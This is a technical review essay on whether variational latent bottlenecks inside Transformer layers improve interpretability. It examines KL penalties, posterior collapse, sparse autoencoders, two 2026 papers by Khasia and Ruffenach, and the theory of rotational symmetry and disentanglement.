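# Do probabilistic latent bottlenecks inside Transformer layers make representations more interpretable?

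## Bottlenecks in Transformer layers and tests of interpretability

A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many image models, is a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in each layer is multiplying a vector by a large matrix of learned weights. This multiplication is called a dense projection because every output number can depend on every input number. Dense projections are one of the main obstacles for interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms a person can follow.

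Most of that research builds tools to study trained networks without changing them. A smaller line of work changes the layer itself, sending part of its signal through a bottleneck, a short vector known as a latent. During training, random noise enters the latent, and the training objective penalizes the information that gets through. Researchers hope the network will then keep only the information the task requires, in a form that people can inspect, label or edit. Khasia (2026), in *Hybrid Dual-Path Linear Transformations for Efficient Transformer Architectures*, put such latents into a small language model and listed interpretability among the likely benefits, but measured only prediction loss, size and speed. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, put them after the attention heads of an image model and examined what individual latents respond to. Such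 direct measurements are scarce. Much of the remaining evidence comes from models that share only some features of this design, so its relevance depends on which features they share.

### Inside a Transformer layer

A Transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text) or image patches and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back through another. The stream may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

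Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It has several heads working in parallel, each with four projections. The query and key projections turn each token's residual vector into two shorter vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another's key, after normalisation, sets the weight of the second token's value vector in the first token's update. The value projection computes these value vectors, and the output projection turns their weighted sum into an update for the residual stream.

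The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. An up projection widens the vector, typically to four times the width of the residual stream. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each coordinate, and a down projection returns the result to the stream's width. Many recent language models add a gate projection, whose output multiplies that of the up projection coordinate by coordinate. Designs with latents differ in which of these matrices they change. Khasia replaced the query, key, value, gate and up projections, while Murphy kept all five and inserted a latent just before the output projection.

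These matrices are hard to interpret partly because of their size. A single projection from 512 dimensions to 512 has 262,144 weights, with no obvious way to group them. They are also hard to interpret because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. A single coordinate may therefore have no meaning of its own, even in a network whose workings are quite orderly.

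### Narrow stages and rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can span. The matrix W below has three rows, but the third is the sum of the first two, so its rank is 2, and it splits into two thinner matrices with W = BA:

```
W = [1 0 1]     B = [1 0]     A = [1 0 1]
    [0 1 1]         [0 1]         [0 1 1]
    [1 1 2]         [1 1]
```

Multiplying the input (2, 1, 3) by A gives (5, 4), and multiplying that by B gives (5, 4, 9), the same result as W gives in one step. The pair (5, 4) is the latent, and the output depends on the input only through it. Some differences between inputs are therefore lost. For example, adding (1, 1, −1) to the input leaves the latent at (5, 4). A low-rank stage uses two smaller matrices like A and B from the start. Projecting 512 dimensions down to 128 and back takes 131,072 weights, half as many as the dense projection.

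Having fewer numbers to look at helps a person who wants to understand the stage. But the two numbers above could be replaced by their sum and difference, (9, 1), and if B were changed to compensate, the output would still be (5, 4, 9). Rank determines how many coordinates the latent has, but not what each one represents. Ordinary attention heads already work in small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and they are still not easy to interpret.

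### Adding noise and a price

The probabilistic version of the bottleneck comes from the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced as a way to learn compact codes for data. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder maps the input to a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of the latent.
2. Training draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and sets the coordinate to z = μ + σε.
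3. A decoder maps the sampled vector to the output.
4. The training loss includes a KL penalty, a charge for the distance between the latent's distribution and a fixed prior, usually the standard normal itself.

Writing the sample as a mean plus scaled noise keeps the randomness outside the learned weights, so ordinary gradient descent can still adjust μ and σ. Inside a Transformer layer, the decoder only has to produce the output the replaced matrix would have supplied, whereas an autoencoder's decoder has to reconstruct the input. Training on the network's own prediction task pushes the bottleneck to keep information.

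"KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a Gaussian with a separate variance for each coordinate (a diagonal Gaussian) and a standard normal prior, it has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

For a coordinate with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, the KL penalty is (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)/2 = (2.25 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.44 nats, or about 2.1 bits. If the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero. The penalty is positive when the mean moves away from 0 or the noise shrinks below 1, which are the two ways the coordinate can carry information about the input.

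Murphy gives a reason for making the latent probabilistic. A real number can in principle hold any amount of detail, so it is hard to define "information" in a deterministic network in a way that can be measured. Noise makes nearby values hard to tell apart, which limits how many distinct messages the latent can transmit.

The average KL penalty is an upper bound on the information that the latent carries about the input, and it can be a loose one. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, use an identity in which the average penalty equals this information plus the divergence between the prior and the distribution of latents pooled over all inputs. If an encoder returned μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 for every input, the penalty would be 1.44 nats each time, but the latent would carry no information about the input.

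### The information bottleneck

The theoretical case for penalizing information is older than the variational autoencoder. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) define the relevant part of a signal X as the information it carries about a second variable, Y. They look for the shortest code for X that keeps as much of that information as possible. For example, a transcript of speech takes up far less room than the sound wave, and it loses nothing relevant if only the words matter.

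Computing these quantities exactly is infeasible for most neural networks. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that a network can train on, and arrived at a simple loss: the usual prediction error plus beta times the KL penalty. (In the formula of Tishby and colleagues beta multiplies the information worth keeping, so a large beta there means little compression. Work on Transformer latents follows the later convention, in which a large beta means a lot.)

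Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a latent of 256 coordinates. The error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without the penalty. Results were best when the latent held roughly 10 to 100 bits. When beta rose above about 0.01, the latent held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and the error rate rose sharply.

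So the method can improve a classifier. However, its standard for a good representation is only that it be short and predictive, and even the shortest possible representation can be unintelligible to people.

### Posterior collapse and the noise-free test

An encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every input, but the latent then carries no information about the input and is useless to the decoder. This failure, called posterior collapse, is common in variational autoencoders, especially for text and when the decoder is powerful enough to predict well on its own. He and colleagues trace it to the start of training, when the encoder lags behind the decoder. Because the decoder gets little use out of the latent, the penalty pulls the latent towards the prior, and training gets stuck in a local optimum. A Transformer layer would seem prone to the same problem, since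 the residual stream carries the input past the latent.

Collapse can be partial. In *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) reserve the term "collapse" for the case in which every coordinate collapses. They use "polarised regime" for a combination of active coordinates, passive ones close to the prior, and mixed ones that are active only for some inputs. Murphy also applies "collapse" to single heads and coordinates, which is a convenient wider usage. Partial collapse may even help someone interpreting the representation, because it leaves fewer coordinates to study, whereas total collapse leaves none.

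Many designs, including Khasia's, sample during training and use only the mean afterward. This makes the output the same on every run and avoids losing accuracy to an unlucky draw. Alemi and colleagues instead averaged over twelve draws, which gave better predictions than a single draw at intermediate values of beta. Murphy kept the noise on and reported the spread over ten validation runs.

This choice affects how to interpret the penalty in nats. If a coordinate's mean is +0.1 for half of the inputs and −0.1 for the other half, with σ = 0.98, the penalty is about 0.005 nats, and the noise in training hides almost all of the difference. With the noise switched off, the sign of the mean separates the two halves perfectly, which is a full bit, or 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore bounds the information the latent carries in training but can greatly understate what it carries when used without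 noise. Clapham and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. When they rescaled the latent codes, adding the passive coordinates gave small but consistent improvements on classification tasks. They suggest that collapse is often a matter of scale and that some information remains.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In this literature, a feature is a direction or coordinate in a representation that someone proposes as one meaningful unit, such as "this text is in French". Networks can hold more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the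 time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition is a different problem from rotation, although both produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. Rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but rotating them back separates them again without loss. With five directions in a plane, no rotation can make them all perpendicular to each other. Because a bottleneck narrows the representation, it leaves room for fewer perpendicular directions and could in principle make superposition worse.

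The usual remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which, unlike a bottleneck, increases the number of dimensions. Researchers train this second, small network on the activations of a finished model, which stays frozen. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the SAE turns an activation vector x into a code c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, then uses the transpose of M to reconstruct an approximation of x from c. Training minimises the squared error of that approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of c. The code can be wider than x, but the penalty keeps most of its entries at zero for any one input, so the SAE approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. SAEs are now routinely used. Google's GemmaScope 2 covers the whole Gemma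 3 family of language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

### Four properties in one claim

The claim that probabilistic latents make a layer readable often bundles up to four properties, and each can occur without the others.

A latent has few dimensions, which leaves less to inspect but does not make those dimensions meaningful, as the sum-and-difference example shows. Low-rank stages without noise can be used to study the effect of low dimensionality by itself.

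The properly probabilistic part of the bottleneck is noise with a KL penalty. This penalizes information and makes the amount measurable, at least while the noise is applied. Whether it also aligns the coordinates with anything meaningful is partly a mathematical question. Relevant experiments include Murphy's image models, text encoders in which the penalty can remove whole vectors, and sparse autoencoders with noise in their codes.

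Sparsity means that only a few latents are active on any one input, however many there are in total. It is easily confused with narrowness, which means having few latents in total, and with sparse weights, which are zeros in the weight matrix and may leave every latent active. A KL penalty can produce something like sparsity by collapsing coordinates, so an apparent benefit of noise may come from having fewer informative coordinates to interpret. Language models with built-in wide, sparse stages show the effect of sparsity without a narrow stage or a KL penalty.

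Finally, supervision means using labels during training to tie a given latent to a given concept. If people can then interpret the latent, the labels are the obvious explanation. Researchers can attribute the interpretability to the noise only if a noise-free version trained with the same labels is less interpretable. Bottlenecks trained on named concepts allow this comparison.

### Inspection, labelling and editing

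"Interpretable" can mean several things, and researchers have mostly measured it with three tests. Cunningham and colleagues ran all three on sparse autoencoder features from the small Pythia language models.

To inspect a latent, a person looks at the inputs that activate it and judges whether they have something in common. One feature was active mostly on apostrophes, especially at higher values, and its weaker activity was on other punctuation. It did not respond to every apostrophe. Separate features responded to those in "we'll" and in "don't". By comparison, the residual stream coordinate that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different levels of activity.

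Labelling replaces that judgement with a score. A language model reads samples of text on which the latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary had an average score of about 0.3. The highest scores were 0.57 ("the number '5'", with some weaker activity on names) and 0.55 (words beginning with "w"), and the lowest were 0.19 (legal terms) and −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object"). A fluent description can therefore predict activity poorly. It is also unclear how far the scores themselves can be trusted.

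Editing means changing the latent while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as intended. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature, the score for "s" fell most, which fits because "s" naturally follows an apostrophe in "let's" or a possessive. The edit also lowered the scores of about 12,000 other tokens, mostly only slightly. A good edit has to be specific as well as effective, and reporting only the intended change doesn't show whether the edit was specific.

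A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Shi and colleagues note that a network may not use a feature that words describe well. Editing such a feature does nothing, even though its label is accurate. Editing a latent can also change the model's output when no one can say what the latent means, because pushing hard enough along almost any direction will change the output.

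## Layers with probabilistic latents tested on prediction

Two language models from 2026 come closest to the design in question. Khasia put variational latents inside the projections of a small Transformer. Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, replaced the ordinary feed-forward units with them. Both report a lower prediction loss than a dense baseline, but neither inspected, labelled or edited a latent. Their papers still offer some evidence on whether the latents carry information and whether the noise and the KL penalty had much effect on what the layers learned, both of which interpretability would depend on.

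### The hybrid dual-path layer

Khasia's layer, the Hybrid Dual-Path Linear operator, replaces a dense projection with two parallel paths and adds their outputs. The block-diagonal path splits the 512 input coordinates into eight groups of 64 and multiplies each group by its own small matrix, so no output in one group depends on the inputs of another. The variational path connects all the coordinates, but only through a 128-dimensional latent. Khasia calls these the local path and the global context path, but both names refer to coordinates within a single token's vector, since neither path moves information between tokens.

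For an input vector x, the layer works as follows:

1. One matrix turns x into 128 means, and another turns it into the logarithms of 128 variances.
2. In training, the layer samples the latent as z = μ + σε. At test time it sets z = μ.
3. A smooth nonlinear function called SiLU acts on each coordinate of z separately.
4. A decoder matrix expands the result to the output width, and the layer adds the output of the block-diagonal path.
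5. In training, the layer computes the KL penalty against a standard normal prior, caps it at ln 2, multiplies it by a beta of 0.001 and adds it to the loss.

Khasia replaced five of the seven projections in each of the model's four layers with hybrid projections, for a total of 20. Khasia kept the output and down projections dense so that coordinates would mix fully where a layer writes to the residual stream.

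The paper's formula for the layer's size gives these counts:

| Weights | 512 to 512 (query, key, value) | 512 to 2,048 (gate, up) |
|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal path | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Encoder for the means | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Encoder for the variances | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Decoder | 65,536 | 262,144 |
| Hybrid total | 229,376 | 524,288 |
| Dense projection | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |

Over four layers, this saves about 4.59 million weights, which matches the drop Khasia reports from 67.11 million parameters to 62.53 million. More than nine-tenths of the saving comes from the gate and up projections. The query, key and value projections shrink by only an eighth, partly because a quarter or more of their weights compute variances, which the model doesn't use at test time. A version without noise would need 163,840 weights instead of the hybrid's 229,376.

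### Loss and speed

Khasia trained the hybrid and a dense baseline on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for 20,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. The final validation loss was 4.3206 for the baseline and 4.2838 for the hybrid, a difference of 0.037 nats per token. In perplexity, that is about 75.2 for the baseline and 72.5 for the hybrid. Halfway through training, the loss was 4.44 for the baseline and 4.38 for the hybrid.

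Both models used the same single random seed, so the paper doesn't show how much the loss varies between runs. The models are also very small. Judging by the dimensions Khasia lists, about 50 million of the baseline's 67 million parameters are in its input and output embedding tables, leaving about 17 million for the layers under study.

The hybrid processed about 270,000 tokens a second, against 480,000 for the baseline, on the same type of Google TPU chip. Khasia attributes the slower speed to the lack of optimised code for the new operations, which is plausible. The hybrid had a lower loss than the baseline after the same number of tokens, but at step 10,000 its slower speed outweighed this advantage. In the time the hybrid took to reach that step and a loss of 4.38, the baseline could have run nearly 18,000 steps, by which point its loss was already close to 4.32.

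### A KL penalty with a ceiling

In Khasia's equations, the loss added for each projection is beta times the average of min(KL, ln 2), where the KL is summed over all 128 coordinates and ln 2 is about 0.69 nats, or one bit. When the KL is above ln 2, the penalty is constant and its gradient is zero, so it does nothing to pull the latent back toward the prior, however far the latent moves. This is a deduction from the published formula, and the paper doesn't mention it. Khasia reports neither the KL nor the variances of the trained latents, so readers can't tell from the paper how often the KL was above ln 2.

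The latents could easily reach the KL ceiling. If every σ is 1, a mean of about 0.1 in each of the 128 coordinates is enough, as is a mean of 1.18 in just one. Because the average KL is an upper bound on information, any latent that carries more than one bit per token on average must exceed the ceiling on some tokens.

Variational autoencoders commonly use the opposite rule, called "free bits". *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016) introduced it to guarantee a minimum of information for each group of latents. In *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) write the penalty for each coordinate as max(λ, KL). This is flat below the threshold λ, so it doesn't push a nearly empty coordinate any closer to the prior. Khasia also says the cap is meant to prevent posterior collapse, and it does stop pushing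 latents that already carry a lot of information. But it keeps pushing those close to the prior, which are the ones at risk of collapse. If both rules applied a threshold of 0.69 nats to the whole latent, only Khasia's penalty would push a latent at 0.5 nats toward the prior, and only the free-bits penalty would push one at 5 nats.

Details of the KL penalty can change how many latent coordinates are active. Li and colleagues trained text autoencoders with 32 latent coordinates on the Penn Treebank, a standard news corpus. With the plain penalty, the latent collapsed completely, with a KL of zero and no active coordinates. A free-bits threshold on the total KL gave 2.95 nats and three active coordinates. Applying the threshold to each coordinate separately gave almost the same total, 2.96 nats, but all 32 coordinates were active. Counting active coordinates to estimate how many distinct things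 the model had learned would therefore give 3 or 32, depending on how the threshold was applied.

The penalty in Khasia's model is also tiny. With 20 projections, a beta of 0.001 and a cap of 0.69, it can add at most 0.014 to a loss above 4. Khasia observes that the added loss stayed small throughout training, neither falling to zero nor exploding, and takes this as a sign that the penalty shaped the latents without dominating the loss. But the cap makes an explosion impossible, and the added loss would also be small and steady if most latents were above the cap. The added loss grew when Khasia also replaced the output and down projections, but the eight extra capped terms would raise the maximum to 0.019 anyway.

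The ceiling also affects the noise. Noise in the latent generally makes prediction harder, so the prediction loss encourages large means and small variances. In a variational autoencoder, the KL penalty counteracts this. Here, only ordinary weight decay counteracts it above 0.69 nats, so the noise could shrink until the trained layer was close to a low-rank stage that had never had any noise. Khasia's results neither confirm nor rule this out. Knowing the average σ in each projection would largely settle the question.

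The paper describes the capped penalty as a stand-in for the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, but it approaches that value gradually and keeps some slope on the way. Capping the KL at ln 2 doesn't reproduce this gradual approach.

### Routes around the latent

Without noise at test time, the variational path is a deterministic computation (a matrix multiplication, a SiLU and a second matrix multiplication). The number of nats measured in training then no longer limits how much information the path can carry.

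The block-diagonal path also lets information bypass the latent. Each block can have full rank, so together the blocks can transmit all 512 dimensions of the input to the output, including changes that leave the 128 means untouched. Only information that moves between groups of coordinates has to go through the latent. Inspecting the latent would therefore show only part of what the projection does, and not necessarily the important part.

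The usual argument for keeping latents active is weaker for Khasia's layer. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out that in a standard variational autoencoder, the latent can reach the output only through the decoder, and forcing coordinates to be active necessarily improves reconstruction. Khasia's layer does no reconstruction and has another path for its input, so an active latent need not be useful.

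Each latent has 128 coordinates, which is small compared with the vector it comes from. But each layer has five latents, so inspecting all of them would mean examining 640 numbers per token, more than the 512 in the residual stream.

### The missing control

Khasia compared only two models, the dense baseline and the complete hybrid. They differ in the block-diagonal structure, the low rank, the noise, the KL penalty, the parameter count and the SiLU in the query, key and value projections, which are normally linear. The SiLU acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the latent's axes a special role regardless of the noise.

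A noise-free control would keep the two paths and the SiLU, set z = μ during training, and drop the penalty. It would be smaller and probably faster than the hybrid. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the 0.037 nats came from the probabilistic part.

Other work makes it likely that a noise-free version would do reasonably well. *BOOST* (2025), a framework for training low-rank language models, gives the formula for CoLA, an existing method that applies one matrix, then a nonlinear function of the SiLU family, then a second matrix. Khasia's variational path does almost exactly this at test time. *LaX* (2025) reports that purely low-rank language models often lose accuracy, but that CoLA has given promising results.

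The gains closest in size to Khasia's come from *NOBLE* (Smith, 2026), which keeps the dense projections and adds a nonlinear low-rank branch to each, without noise. In a language model of about 250 million parameters, a rank-64 branch with GELU, a function similar to SiLU, lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.948. The best nonlinearity Smith tried lowered it to 2.926. These gains of 0.023 and 0.045 are on either side of Khasia's 0.037. The comparison is rough because Smith's branch adds parameters, while Khasia's layer removes them. Still, a nonlinear branch can produce a gain of this size by itself, so noise is not needed to explain Khasia's result.

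### Claims of control and disentanglement

Khasia concludes that the bottleneck forces the model to learn a "disentangled, noise-robust representation of global context". In a disentangled representation, each coordinate follows one factor, such as tense or topic, and ignores the others. One could test for this by changing a single factor in the input and recording which coordinates change, but Khasia ran no such test. The paper's argument rests on the KL penalty, which by its own equations has no gradient once a latent exceeds 0.69 nats. Even a working penalty might still not match each coordinate to a separate factor. Khasia didn't test robustness to noise either.

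Khasia describes the latent as "a handle for inference-time intervention that is unavailable in deterministic networks", and suggests doing arithmetic on latents or holding some of them fixed, but the experiments include no such intervention. A low-rank stage without noise would offer the same 128 numbers to adjust, and Khasia's own model is deterministic at inference. Noise during training might still help, because a decoder that has seen randomly shifted latents may cope better with small deliberate shifts later. That would depend on how much noise was left by the end of training, and on the edits being no larger than the noise.

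Khasia's remaining suggestions for future work are continual learning, small networks that generate latents for a larger one, and aligning the representations of separately trained models. Averaging the weights of two networks works badly partly because equivalent units can be in a different order in each. Khasia proposes matching the distributions of their latents instead, but this may not solve the problem, because a standard normal prior stays the same when its coordinates are reordered. Two models could both fit the prior perfectly while coordinate 7 represented different things in each.

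### Variational neurons

*Variational Distributional Neuron* (Ruffenach, 2026) puts the probabilistic latent in the individual neuron. The unit is called EVE, for Elemental Variational Expanse. It computes a mean and a variance from its input, samples a latent from them and passes on a result based on the latent, whereas an ordinary neuron computes just one number from its input. In the original version, each latent has one dimension and its own KL penalty against a standard normal prior. As the variance goes to zero, the unit becomes an ordinary neuron.

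The language model replaces the feed-forward units in each Transformer block with a bank of more elaborate versions of these neurons and leaves attention unchanged. Each neuron has a small memory, and its prior is no longer fixed. The prior's mean depends on its own previous value and on the neuron's previous latent, so the prior becomes a learned prediction of what the neuron will do next.

With a learned prior, a low KL can mean that a latent carries no information or only that it is predictable. Suppose that a neuron's latent stays around 1.5, with σ = 1, throughout a French passage. The KL at each token would be about 1.1 nats against a standard normal prior, but zero against a learned prior with mean 1.5 and σ = 1, although the latent would be just as informative about the language of the text.

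Ruffenach adds a second control, on the average of the squared means, μ², which the papers call latent energy. If the energy is too low, the neuron has presumably stopped using its latent, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. The language model is therefore trained to keep the energy near a target and within a band around it. Earlier versions could also enforce the band directly by rescaling the weights that compute the mean. For example, if the energy is 0.04 and the band starts at 0.09, multiplying those weights by 1.5 raises the energy to 0.09.

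Like the KL, the energy can be above zero even when a neuron carries no information. A neuron whose mean is 0.3 for every input has an energy of 0.09, which is within that band.

### Prediction, calibration and idle layers

Ruffenach trained compact models on WritingPrompts-Filtered, a dataset of story prompts and the stories written for them. Two experiments compared variational neurons with a deterministic baseline of the same overall architecture:

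| Measure | 2,000 examples: deterministic | 2,000 examples: variational | 19,925 examples: deterministic | 19,925 examples: variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (nats per token) | 5.5417 | 5.2896 | 4.7795 | 4.6572 |
| Next-token accuracy | 15.3% | 17.5% | 22.6% | 24.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| Average loss on the worst predictions | 13.51 | 12.51 | 12.14 | 11.82 |

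Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are right. The variational model predicted better on both datasets. Its calibration error was lower on the smaller dataset but higher on the larger one, even though the design's main selling point is its handling of uncertainty. The paper gives no spread over random seeds and no parameter counts, so it is hard to judge how evenly matched the models were.

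Most of the variational layers did very little. In the larger comparison, the KL was 0.188 in the first layer and about 0.000009 in the second and third, and the learned weights that combine the layers for the final prediction gave the first layer 94%. Because the prior is learned, a near-zero KL alone doesn't prove that the other two layers had collapsed. Another pair of runs, on about the same amount of data, provides better evidence. In the one Ruffenach calls Run B, the latent energy in the second and third layers was also close to zero (about 0.00002). The means hardly moved from zero whatever the input, so those latents carried almost no information about it.

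Run A's second layer remained active, with a KL of 0.192, but its cross-entropy was slightly worse than Run B's, at 4.7370 against 4.7217. A model can evidently predict well even when its latents are empty or highly unstable. In two further runs, on 10,000 examples, the third layer's energy was 551 in one and 14 in the other, but their cross-entropies differed by only 0.005. Ruffenach similarly concludes that prediction quality, useful depth and internal stability are separate properties and need separate measurements.

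### Regularisation on a small dataset

The gain over the baseline may simply come from regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Adding noise is one of the oldest ways to regularise a model. Smith notes that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to a classic penalty on functions that change too abruptly.

Regularisation may explain the variational model's advantage in the larger comparison. The deterministic model's validation loss was lowest after three passes through the data, at 4.7795, then rose to 4.8626 and 5.0190, the usual sign of overfitting. The variational model's loss kept falling until training stopped after five passes. Its advantage was also larger on the smaller dataset, at 0.25 nats with 2,000 examples and 0.12 with 19,925. Regularisation would produce that pattern because overfitting is usually worse with less data,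 although the two experiments' training also differed in other ways.

If that is the explanation, a regulariser that needs less compute might do as well, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Another useful control would be noise of the same size without the KL penalty or the energy band. Ruffenach reports neither test. Alternatively, the model may have had less capacity to overfit because only one of its feed-forward layers was working.

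Ruffenach's other experiments show that variational neurons don't always improve prediction. In *Variational Distributional Neuron*, the deterministic version had lower squared error, averaged over five seeds, on all three forecasting datasets where Ruffenach compared the two: 0.139 against 0.466 for electricity use, 0.371 against 1.116 for road traffic, and 0.177 against 0.189 for weather. Ruffenach presents the neuron as a way to measure and adjust internal computation, and accepts that it won't always beat an ordinary one.

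A follow-up paper, *Exploring the Dimensions of a Variational Neuron* (Ruffenach, 2026), found gains on some tables of numerical data. Squared error fell from 0.305 to 0.198 for concrete strength and from 0.281 to 0.260 for California house prices. On the very small Boston housing dataset, though, the deterministic model had the lower error, 0.305 against 0.381, so having little data isn't enough for the noise to help. Regularisation is still the simplest explanation for the language-model result, but only a comparison with a regularised baseline could establish it.

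### Uncertainty statistics and features

Ruffenach often describes the neurons' internal statistics as interpretable. They are interpretable in the sense that a person can look up a layer's KL, its latent energy or the share of neurons outside the band and know what the number means, but this is different from knowing what a latent represents.

When the language model is run several times on the same text, the sampled latents and the predictions differ from run to run. In the larger comparison, the flip rate, which measures how often resampling changed the most likely next token, was about 25%. Ruffenach also reports mutual information, which in its usual form is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For example, suppose one run gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averaged prediction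 has an entropy of 0.69 nats and each individual prediction has 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37 nats. If both runs had given 0.5 and 0.5, the mutual information would be zero, even though the averaged prediction would have the same entropy.

The language model averaged 0.136 on this measure. The baseline scored zero because it has no noise and gives the same prediction every time. The difference shows that the noise affects the output. Tests such as calibration, where the results were mixed, are needed to check whether the resulting uncertainty is accurate.

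The average KL, the energy and the position relative to the band don't depend on what a latent represents. If we record a fixed-prior neuron's mean and variance for every token in a dataset, then shuffle the records so that each token gets another token's values, all three stay exactly the same, even though the latent no longer has any connection to the text. These statistics therefore can't distinguish a neuron that responds to direct speech from one that responds to an arbitrary mixture of things.

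The statistics may still help to spot bad training runs early. Over 60 forecasting runs, the test error had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of neurons outside the band and 0.35 with the KL. But a high KL doesn't mean that a latent has captured something useful. When Ruffenach widened each neuron's latent from 1 dimension to 16 on the electricity data, the reported KL rose from 67 to more than 30,000 and the best validation error roughly quadrupled.

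Looking for features would require inspecting the tokens on which each neuron's mean is highest, as Cunningham and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. In the larger of the two matched comparisons, only the first layer would offer much chance of finding any.

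## Theory: whether the axes of a Gaussian latent carry meaning

Neither Khasia nor Ruffenach directly measured whether individual coordinates carry meaning, so the case that they do rests on theory. The idea that a KL penalty disentangles coordinates comes from variational autoencoders for images, in which a single coordinate sometimes tracks the position of an object or the angle of a face. Researchers now understand fairly well why this happens. The independent noise in each coordinate influences which way the axes point, while the standard normal prior does not. This noise favours the directions in which the latent affects the output most and least, which may not match any concept people can name.

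### Rotating a standard normal

Suppose that two coordinates of a latent, u and v, stand for the tense and the formality of a sentence, and that over a whole dataset they are independent and standard normal. Now replace them with

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (v − u)/√2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. Both new coordinates have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and their covariance is zero, so they are again independent standard normals, but each mixes tense with formality. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same output as before. Every rotation fits the prior equally well, though some other changes do not fit it. For example, the plain sum u + v has variance 2 instead of 1.

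Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove the same for the training objective. Rotating the encoder's distribution and undoing the rotation in the decoder leaves the loss unchanged for any rotationally symmetric prior. In their example, three latents represent the angle of a face, its skin brightness and its hair length. Rotation turns each latent into a mixture of all three, and the first becomes 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. The network still reconstructs faces equally well, but none of its latents has a simple meaning.

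A larger beta doesn't remove the problem. The β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with beta above 1, is the standard starting point for learning disentangled representations. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes it as an information bottleneck whose task is reconstruction. Raising beta pushes the coordinates towards independence because the average penalty includes the mismatch between the pooled latents and the prior, but a and b are just as independent as u and v. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) also finds that rotating the latents leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged under the usual Gaussian prior. It reports that simple changes to the prior can break this symmetry and improve disentanglement, with little or no harm to reconstruction. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) reports that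 most Transformer-based variational autoencoders for language still use the Gaussian prior because it is easy to compute with and optimise.

### The impossibility theorem

Breaking the symmetry of the prior doesn't, in general, determine whether the axes carry meaning. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any latent z that has more than one coordinate and whose density is a product of one density per coordinate. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

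Coordinates can be mixed without changing their joint distribution even when that distribution isn't rotationally symmetric. If points are spread uniformly over a square, we can stretch each axis so that its coordinate becomes normal, rotate the plane, and then reverse the stretching. The points fill the square uniformly again, but each new coordinate depends on both original ones.

Suppose a learning method finds a representation in which each coordinate depends on only one coordinate of z. A second model, with f(z) as its latent and a decoder that first undoes f, would have generated exactly the same data. No amount of data can show which model is the true one, so a method that uses only the data must produce a representation that is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

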